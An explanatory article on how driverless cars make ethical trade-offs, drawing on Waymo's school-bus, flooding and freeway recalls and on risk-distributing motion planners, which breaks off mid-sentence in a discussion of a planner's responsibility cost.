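# Ethical Decisions in Real Time by Autonomous Systems, and How They Are Tested in Simulation

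## How an autonomous system decides, and where ethics enters

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each action. Driverless cars, drones, care robots and some software agents are examples. Their choices can put people at risk or involve conflicting obligations, and they often have to choose within a fraction of a second, in situations their designers did not foresee. Engineers, philosophers and regulators study how they should choose. Testers can't rehearse near-fatal situations with real pedestrians, so much of the testing happens in simulators. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars, because their failures happen on public roads and leave public records.

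In a typical driverless car, judgements about people are built into ordinary engineering settings, such as distances, weights and orders of priority, rather than into a component labelled "ethics". Someone chose these settings long before the car went on the road. Following one decision through the software helps show where the judgements are.

### One decision, many times a second

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a car driving through a town. A school is on the right, a school bus is waiting on the left, and lessons have just finished. The road ahead is empty, but children may be about to step out from between the parked vehicles.

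The car first has to sense all this. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor does on the company's driverless taxis. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures the shapes of things. Cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving software, describes the modules that usually handle the next steps. Perception detects the objects around the car, here the bus and the parked vehicles. Prediction estimates where they will move. Planning computes a safe path to the destination, and control converts that path into steering and acceleration. Most of the ethical questions arise in the planner, the part of the system that chooses the next action from what the car has sensed and predicted.

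The car then repeats the whole loop. In Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, one pass through the loop is called a "frame". According to *SafePlanner* (2026), Apollo's planner uses the car's surroundings to pick one of 14 scene types at every frame, such as an unprotected right turn at a traffic light. On the research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025), the planning cycle took 37.54 milliseconds on average, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers about half a metre. The control cycle took 5.43 milliseconds on average. When it overran its 10-millisecond target, which happened less than 0.3% of the time, the vehicle reused the previous solution. The simulated car in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) refreshed its sensors ten times a second, issued commands twenty times a second and planned 5.4 seconds ahead in steps of 0.3 seconds. A bystander would see one decision to slow down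 for the school, but the car is making a series of small revisions, each based on slightly newer information than the last.

The modules are no longer always separate programs. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's commercial cars now run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose neural network, which the company trained end to end, adjusting all the stages together. The model still performs the modules' functions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate layer then checks. A slower component helps interpret unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around if a vehicle is burning ahead, even if the lane beside it is clear.

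### Where the judgements about people sit

The clearest example is the safety distance, which was 0.3 metres for the planner in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*. A larger distance makes the car hesitate at narrow gaps, while a smaller one gives anyone on the other side of the gap less protection from the car's mistakes. Whoever sets the distance is therefore deciding how much of other people's safety the car gives up to make progress.

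Cost weights do the same thing less visibly. Many planners generate a set of candidate paths, assign each a cost and choose the one with the lowest. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) adds up costs for risk, comfort and mobility, which means reaching the destination quickly. It defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the resulting harm, which is the estimated severity of injury to a person on a scale from 0 to 1.

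Some invented numbers show what a weight means in practice. Suppose that passing the school at full speed carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision with harm 0.5, which is a risk of 0.00005. Passing slowly carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of a collision with harm 0.25, which is a risk of 0.000005, but takes four seconds longer. The planner will choose the slow path only if its weight makes a full unit of harm equivalent to more than 4 ÷ 0.000045 seconds of delay, or about 25 hours. Almost anyone shown this figure would set the weight far higher, but an engineer tuning a car for smooth progress may never see it. Societies make the same trade-off when they set urban speed limits, which Geisslinger and colleagues describe as implicit judgements about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of traffic flow.

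Some priorities are explicit. The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) requires software to accept damage to animals or property in a conflict if that prevents injury to a person. Others look more like manners. The reporter Katherine Bindley recalls in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that Waymo's early cars always gave way when they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another driver. Waymo has since made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive", a change that affects who waits. The company says overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and it may well be right. Tesla leaves part of a similar decision to the customer. The manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a driver-assistance system that a human must watch, lists speed profiles from "Sloth", which stays under the speed limit, to "Mad Max",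 which drives fastest and changes lanes often.

Ethical judgements can also be hidden in software upstream of the planner. Some prediction software assumes that other road users will respond to the car's planned movements. Ullrich and colleagues report that this leads to more aggressive driving, because the planner can assume others will make room. Predicting their movements without reference to the car's plan makes the car more reactive and less assertive. This seemingly technical choice therefore affects how the car treats other people on the road. A network trained end to end may have no single number to inspect, since the trade-offs lie in the training data and the rewards.

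### Three kinds of uncertainty

The planner never has full information, and it matters what sort of information is missing.

A car's cameras cannot see a child standing between two parked vans, so the car can only infer from the school, the bus and the hour that a child might be there. Ullrich and colleagues compare this street with a motorway that has a queue in the right-hand lane. The sensors detect much the same free space in both places, but the car can reasonably use it on the motorway and should not do so at full speed outside the school. They judge that human drivers are still better at interpreting this kind of context, including whether it is a weekday or a holiday.

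An autonomous vehicle may not know what other road users will do. Its sensors can detect a school bus perfectly without showing whether the bus is about to pull out. The software can't observe the driver's intention, so it works with probabilities.

A decision can also involve value uncertainty, which is doubt or disagreement about which outcome is right rather than about the facts. The Ethics Commission considered an emergency in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only remaining question is how many of them to save. It thought it reasonable to demand the course of action in which the fewest people die, but its members could not fully agree and asked for further study. Better sensors would help with the hidden child and better prediction with the bus, but neither would have helped the commission. A forecast that the bus has a 30% chance of moving off can be checked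 by observing many buses, but there is no comparable check on a claim about whose life to save.

### Dilemmas and the everyday sharing of risk

An ethical dilemma is a situation in which every available action breaks at least one of the ethical rules the system is meant to keep. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of technical methods, use nearly the same definition and add that a decision has to be made all the same. Nothing in it requires a crash. Imagine a car that can let an ambulance through only by mounting the kerb: it either breaks a traffic rule or holds up the ambulance, and quite possibly nobody gets hurt. A care robot whose patient refuses medicine is in the same position, between the patient's health and the patient's right to decide. (The Ethics Commission discussed such robots in passing and came down on the side of the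 patient's right to decide.)

Policy documents on cars often use "dilemma" in a narrower sense. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word for critical situations in which the car will inevitably harm someone and its behaviour determines whom. That definition excludes the ambulance case. The difference matters when people argue about how rare dilemmas are, because conflicts between rules are presumably far more common than forced choices between victims.

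Most driving involves no dilemma in either sense. When a car overtakes a cyclist, every extra half metre of space it leaves brings it closer to the oncoming lane. Any distance a sensible driver would consider is within the rules, and there will almost certainly be no collision. But the car's choice of distance divides a small amount of risk among the cyclist, the oncoming driver and its own passenger. A fleet that makes the same choice millions of times will affect the casualty figures.

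### From choosing victims to managing risk

Three documents shaped how people think about these decisions. The first was the German code of 2017, a set of twenty rules written by an Ethics Commission that the transport minister had appointed. Its members included a former constitutional judge, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under the code, cars should drive defensively so that dilemmas do not arise. When a car must choose between one life and another, the commission held, no one can program the answer in advance in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". The ninth rule forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and forbids setting victims off against one another, but it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

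The commission answers this apparent contradiction with an analogy to vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be in a crash, a policy of minimizing injuries can be in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later harms. The argument holds only if the policy lowers the risk to every road user equally, which is hard to achieve. A car that steers towards the smaller number of people benefits someone who usually walks alone less than someone who usually walks in a group.

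A year later, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) published *The Moral Machine experiment*, the results of an online game in which visitors judged crashes that a driverless car could not avoid. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, players chose between the outcome if the car swerved and the outcome if it stayed on course. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 0.49 higher than that of sparing an old one. This preference conflicts with the ninth German rule, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers who follow the rule to expect a backlash the first time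 a car sacrifices children. Preferences also differed substantially between three broad clusters of countries.

It is doubtful how much of this reflects what people want from cars. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran further studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish for unequal treatment came from how the game posed the question. The game copied the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Players had to click on one of two groups, so they could not answer that the car should ignore age. The game also showed them exactly who would die, information no planner has. Awad and colleagues themselves noted that the more common task is distributing the risk of harm.

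The EU's expert group centred its advice on ordinary risk management rather than dilemmas. Its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had also worked on the Moral Machine, so the group had not simply overlooked dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues treat them "as a limit case of risk management", partly because it is hard to say when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. Under their fifth recommendation, if cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, regulators may require cars to slow down near them and give them more space, provided that total harm to other groups does not rise. The group says this would correct an existing inequality and denies that it values a cyclist's safety more highly than other people's.

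The sixth recommendation deals with the crash itself. A car's action in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's principles throughout the events leading up to it, and if no reasonable and practicable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. This avoids ranking victims, but it depends heavily on what "reasonable and practicable" means, and it gives a planner little help in the last half second before a crash. Awad and colleagues had argued that people need to agree on an answer for those cases, however rare, and it is still disputed whether such cases deserve their own tests.

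### Operating conditions and closed-loop simulation

If avoiding the dilemma is the main duty, the first decision is where the car may drive at all, and it is made before the car sets off. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car is approved to run, including places, weather and speeds. The Ethics Commission described highly automated cars as able to take over the whole driving task for defined types of road, ranges of speed and surroundings, and it listed restriction to controllable traffic environments among the ways to prevent dilemmas. An operator that keeps its cars out of snow prevents them from facing choices they would make badly, but people in snowy towns then go without the service. The limits also affect how a safety record should be interpreted, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn against comparing cars tested in good weather with humans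 who drove in bad weather.

To examine the whole sequence before a crash, developers need a test in which the car's early choices affect what happens later. A scenario is a full description of one test situation: the place, the conditions, the other actors and how they move. The simplest way to run one is to replay recorded traffic around the car under test, but then, as Waymo notes, the other vehicles don't react to anything the car does. In a closed-loop simulation, the tested system's actions change what happens next. If the car on the street by the school brakes hard for a child, a recorded van behind it continues along its recorded path, even straight through the car. In a closed loop, the simulated van responds but may not stop in time. If it doesn't, braking for the child has moved some of the risk onto the people in the two vehicles, which the replay could not have shown.

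## How unforeseen situations bring a system's priorities into conflict

A simulator can run only the scenarios that someone has described or has programmed it to generate. Likewise, when designers set distances, weights and orders of priority, they can allow only for the situations they think of. Cars meet other situations on the road, in which two settings that each looked sensible can require opposite actions.

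### Why no list of situations is long enough

Suppose a team describes a stretch of road with 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether a lane is closed and whether a police officer is directing traffic. The conditions form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples (30 × 29 × 28 ÷ 6), few enough for the team to discuss each one. But a complete description specifies all 30 conditions, and there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible descriptions. One person reviewing one description per minute, around the clock, would need about 2,000 years. A 31st condition would double the number of descriptions. Real conditions also come in degrees, since water on a road can be one centimetre deep or fifty.

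Many of these combinations make no difference, because most conditions don't affect most decisions. Designers give the system general priorities, such as staying clear of people, obeying signals and letting buses through, rather than a separate response for each combination. The planner then applies whichever priorities are relevant. This works well as long as the priorities don't conflict. Among a billion combinations, some will make them conflict, and although testers search simulators for such cases before release, they can't expect to find them all.

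A large fleet also meets rare situations often. If it makes half a million trips a week, a situation that arises once in a million trips will occur about every two weeks. There may be many such situations, and a thousand equally rare ones would together affect about 500 trips a week. Road testing before launch gives limited protection, because even after a million test trips there is about a 37% chance that a particular one of these situations has never occurred.

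The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, reasoned similarly in October 2025, when it had a single news report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's records later confirmed that they had.

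### Three explanations for a wrong action

When a car does the wrong thing in an unforeseen situation, the software may have failed to perceive something, for example by treating a line of traffic cones as clutter beside an open lane. It may instead have perceived everything that mattered but put the wrong priority first, or the car may have been in a true dilemma.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the car would have done with perfect information and the same priorities. If it would have acted correctly, the fault was in its perception. If it would have acted wrongly even though a correct action was available, the fault was in how its priorities were ranked. If no correct action was available, neither better sensors nor a different ranking would have let the car follow all its rules.

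We can try this on three real cases, all Waymo recalls, because a manufacturer that recalls a product in the United States must describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA. No customer has to take a car to a garage in these recalls, because Waymo owns all the affected cars and changes their software or permitted routes itself.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus withdraws the signals. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had a second priority of not holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Cities have good reason to want this feature, because a driverless car that blocks a bus is a nuisance.

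For some time the two priorities did not conflict. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, and it deployed the software widely in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. To get out of the way, it drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

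The unexpected condition was therefore partly inside the software. Nobody had altered the feature for priority vehicles, and a test of it in July would presumably have found nothing wrong, but a change in a different module set off the conflict. The argument from combinations applies to software features as much as to weather and road layouts, and a developer that updates its software every few weeks keeps creating new combinations.

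Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on. The incident in the news report happened in Atlanta on the same date. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street towards the right side of the bus and stopped. It then turned right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front, and drove the full length of the other side. On the way, it passed close to children getting off.

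Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. After the update, avoiding obstructing other vehicles no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions.

The main problem was how the car ranked its priorities, although a factual mistake triggered the failure. With perfect information, the car would usually have stayed put, because a school bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to leave. But if the car had been holding up a city bus behind it, the old ranking would have sent it past the children even with correct information. The car faced no dilemma, since staying still was both lawful and safe.

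### Incidents after the school bus fix

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the software changes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

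Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is compatible with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened in the winter. However, the lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement because not every incident leads to one, and the first event in Waymo's recall filing did not. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when there are few school buses to pass. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't work out whether the rate is falling. A recall query also doesn't mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

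NHTSA now wants to establish what caused the later incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of one of them in March 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) concerns an empty Waymo car in Austin on the morning of 12 January, about two months after the fix. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a prompt to a remote assistant, a human who advises cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

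The new ranking was probably working here, because the car stopped and its software sought confirmation before moving. But the human whom Waymo had put there as a safeguard failed to perceive the signals. If other incidents after November 2025 were like this one, the original repair may have done what Waymo intended, and cars could still keep passing school buses for a different reason.

### Flooded roads

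On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its sensors detected water that its software classified as potentially too deep to cross. The car slowed but still drove in. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, as TPR's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt.

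NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop when they detected floodwater. Waymo did not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it, so the design priority must be inferred. The most likely one is keeping up with traffic. Most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stopped for every large puddle on a 40 mph road would risk being hit from behind. Slowing down is a sensible response to ordinary standing water, but not to a flood strong enough to carry a car away. The Next Web attributed the failure to the lack of any "hard-stop condition" for water in the car's path, which fits Waymo's description, though Waymo did not use those words in the filing.

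This looks like another wrong ranking of priorities. The car detected the hazard, and even if its sensors could not measure the depth, the software should have treated that uncertainty as a reason to stop. The situation was probably not a dilemma. Stopping on a fast road carries some risk, and has caused harm in some cases, but a car that has already slowed down can generally stop with its hazard lights on. Waymo's description of the defect also implies that stopping was the right action.

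Waymo's remedy differed from the one for school buses. On the day of the accident, the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars operate, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. The interim measure tries to keep the cars from encountering deep water but does not change how they respond to it.

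That depends on someone knowing where the water will be. On 20 May, one month later, storms hit Atlanta and another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, and San Antonio had been without service since late April. The company told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory went out. It did not answer the paper's question about what a car would do if the flooding had a cause other than weather, such as a burst main. A restriction based on forecasts covers only the causes of flooding that its designers thought of, a weakness it shares with any other list of situations.

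### Closed lanes on freeways

The third recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo described two groups of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a closed freeway ramp and into construction zones a total of six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones marking a closed lane and drove into freeway lanes with active construction.

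The Phoenix events were perception failures. Waymo said the cars did not recognise the signs, and there is no evidence that competing priorities were involved.

The Bay Area events are harder to classify. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. Keeping away from hazards was a design priority. Waymo did not name the hazards, but a slow lorry or a stopped car would fit. Drivers normally avoid such a hazard by moving into the next lane, which works well if the lane is open. In these events, the lane had unexpectedly been given over to road workers, who had no reason to expect traffic in it. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars missed the zone and how many detected it but gave it too little weight.

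Seven cars did much the same thing in one area on one day, which suggests a standing road layout rather than seven separate emergencies. Waymo also called the prioritisation inappropriate. The cars therefore probably did not face a dilemma between hitting something in their own lane and entering a closed one, though that could happen in principle.

Waymo addressed both possible causes. It improved how its cars recognized construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

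Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). It updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A department spokesman told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came after Waymo's corrections in response to the May events (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents.

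A second recall filed at the same time concerned a brief fault in perception. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally treat the instruction as still in force while the view was blocked, but the software apparently did not. Waymo completed an update to the software on 6 November.

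### Why true dilemmas are missing from the recalls

As far as the public record shows, the car had an acceptable option in each of these cases. It could have stayed behind the bus, stopped short of the water or braked in its own lane. This supports the view of the German Ethics Commission and the EU's expert group that developers should focus mostly on ordinary driving rather than on forced choices between victims.

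Recalls are weak evidence of how often dilemmas occur, however. A manufacturer files a recall when it finds a defect, meaning the car should have done something else. A car in a true dilemma breaks a rule whatever it does, so its behaviour may not look like a defect, and the manufacturer may have no remedy to file.

A small change turns the school bus case into a dilemma. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a car that has stopped for the bus, and the car can clear the way only by driving past the stop arm. Most people would probably want the car to wait until the children are safely out of the road and then move. Designers would have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, for a situation they may not have foreseen.

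### How a good average can hide rare failures

Despite these recalls, the best independent comparison suggests that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, published the comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July. It found that the cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The 40% figure is some evidence against the concern that driverless cars provoke crashes by braking oddly.

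Crash rates for automated and human driving are hard to compare because federal rules require companies to report even trivial crashes involving automation, while the figures for human drivers come from police records. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the incidents met or possibly met this standard. The method depends on the coders' judgement and on how fully the companies described the incidents. People also don't report every crash that they should, so the study may well understate the human crash rate and therefore Waymo's advantage. The results apply only to the driverless cars studied, and the researchers warn that coding descriptions by hand won't remain feasible as fleets grow.

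The 68% figure and the recalls are compatible, partly because a crash rate counts only crashes. Waymo knew of no collisions from the behaviour in the school bus recall and reported none from the closed freeway lanes in the autumn, so those incidents would add nothing to the rate, however alarming they were for people nearby. Waymo also said in the school bus filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while a car drove past a bus. A car can be very good at avoiding people but poor at deciding when it should stand still, and its skill at avoiding people will keep those poor decisions out of the crash statistics.

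Even when rare conflicts end in crashes, they have little effect on an average over all driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 1.28, which is 68% fewer. A certain kind of conflict arises once every million miles, and the driverless car crashes in 10% of these conflicts while a human would crash in 1%. The car is ten times as likely as a human to crash in them, yet they account for only 0.1 of its 1.28 crashes. If engineers brought it up to the human standard, its overall advantage would rise only from 68% to about 70%, so a regulator who looked only at the total would hardly notice the defect.

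Averages also don't show when cars in a fleet repeat the same mistake. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, so when one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake for as long as the situation lasts, as the seven cars in the Bay Area did. Averages also don't show who bears the risk. Schoolchildren and road workers benefit from a lower crash rate in ordinary traffic like everyone else, but they bear nearly all the danger from these two defects. Bonnefon and colleagues' advice about cyclists reflects a similar concern, that harm can be unfairly distributed even when the total falls.

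A more informative figure for a rare conflict would be the number of failures per encounter, such as violations per thousand stopped school buses, for both driverless cars and human drivers. Humans might not do well on this measure. According to the NTSB, five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company did not include the figures in its filing.

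## Choosing a manoeuvre by distributing risk

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses because the software put two priorities in the wrong order. Some research planners avoid fixed rankings by expressing competing claims as amounts of risk and weighing them against each other. When a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a lorry approaching, no rule puts either the cyclist or the car's passenger first. The planner estimates how much risk each possible path would place on each person, then picks the path with the best score. People still have to decide what counts as "best", but they define it in a formula that outsiders can read and check.

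The best-documented planner of this type comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023 and released the code. Geisslinger's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives a longer account and more tests.

### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

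In each cycle, the planner generates a set of candidate paths. It chooses target states that differ in speed and sideways position on the road, and joins the car's present state to each one with a smooth curve. Each path covers the next two seconds, and the planner generates a new set every tenth of a second.

A neural network then predicts where the other road users will go, using their recent positions, the positions of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it, which is wider when the prediction is less certain. The planner calculates the chance of a collision at each moment by adding up the probability that falls inside its own car's outline. It combines three spreads, centred on the other vehicle's front, middle and rear, to allow for that vehicle's length.

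The harm from a collision depends mainly on how much it changes a person's speed. For road users A and B, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,u,\qquad u=\sqrt{(v_A-v_B\cos\alpha)^2+(v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, *α* is the angle between their directions of travel and *u* is the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction means that the lighter party takes most of the change. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind while travelling 10 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6.

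Another formula converts the change in speed into harm:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=c_1\Delta v+c_{\text{area}}-c_0$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, so that *H* estimates the probability of a serious or worse injury. They fitted one set for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The coefficient *c*_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reuse the formula and list values of 4.457 for *c*₀, 0.177 for *c*₁ and 0.244 for *c*_area in a side impact. With these values, doubling the change in speed from 10 to 20 metres per second roughly quadruples the harm, from 0.08 to 0.34.

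In the crash records, an impact on the driver's side looks worse than the same impact on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues removed this difference from the formula by treating the two sides alike. They left out property damage, age and sex, in line with the German Ethics Commission's rules. They also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Because *H* is the probability of passing a threshold of severity, a death and a survivable serious injury count equally.

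For each path, the planner calculates the risk to each person at every moment of the two seconds and uses the highest value as the path's risk to that person. Adding the values together would count the same possible crash many times.

### Ruling out paths before comparing them

The planner next sorts the paths into four validity levels. The lowest level holds paths that the car could not physically drive. The second holds paths that would lead to a collision if followed as planned, and the third holds paths that exceed a preset maximum acceptable risk. The top level holds paths that pass every check. The planner then chooses the path with the lowest cost from the highest level that contains any paths.

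If there are valid paths, the planner compares them on risk, comfort and mobility combined. If there are none, it compares the available paths on risk alone. When every path is dangerous, it distributes the risk by the same formulas it uses when overtaking a bicycle, rather than by a separate routine for dilemmas. The EU's expert group recommended much the same approach.

Geisslinger shows the effect of the maximum risk with a simulated car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a maximum, the car overtook, because the planner penalised driving so far below the target speed more heavily than the added risk. With the maximum set at 10⁻⁷, a value picked for illustration, the car stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking or safe distances. The result depended on the planning horizon. With a horizon of one second instead of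 two, the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking, so a car might start a manoeuvre before the danger fell within the horizon.

### Four ways to score a set of risks

The risk part of the cost combines four principles. Let *R*ᵢ be the risk to person *i*, *H*ᵢ the harm that person would suffer, and *n* the number of risks being compared.

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$$

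$$J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma},\ \gamma\ge 1 \qquad\qquad J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i,\ 0\le r_i<1$$

*J*_B is the average risk. Minimizing it minimizes total risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle. *J*_E is the average difference between pairs of risks, so it is zero when everyone's risk is equal. *J*_M, the maximin cost, depends only on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and the exponent *γ* reduces it to a size comparable with the other costs. *J*_R is the responsibility cost, which the planner subtracts.

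Geisslinger argues that no single principle is good enough, and gives a counterexample to each of the first three. Each counterexample has two people and two options.

| Principle used alone | Option it chooses | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, no risk to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each |
| Equality | Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, no risk to the other |
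| Smallest worst harm | Certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each |

The equality case is the most alarming because, under that principle, the greatest possible injury to both people is better than a small chance of a minor injury to one of them.

When calculating the equality cost, the planner compares the risks from each possible collision separately. It calculates the car's risk of colliding with everyone nearby, but for everyone else it calculates only the risk of colliding with the car. If it added up the car's risks before comparing them, the car would always seem to be in more danger than anyone else, and the equality principle would tend to protect it.

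The responsibility cost gives less weight to the risk of people who cause a danger. The planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible for avoiding it and discounts part of the cyclist's risk. The fraction *r*ᵢ sets the size of the discount. Motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility because their mass adds danger to traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues left it to future research to set *r*ᵢ for particular violations. They also admit that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

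Subtracting a cost creates a hazard of its own. In the 2022 preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues gave *J*_R the same weight as the average risk, *w*_B, and said this would stop the planner from increasing a responsible person's risk for no benefit. The formula as printed doesn't guarantee that. Take two people, one of whom has a responsibility of 0.6. That person's risk *R* adds 0.5*R* to the average, but the responsibility cost takes away 0.6*R*, so the total falls as the person's danger rises. The dissertation's version divides the responsibility cost by the number of risks:

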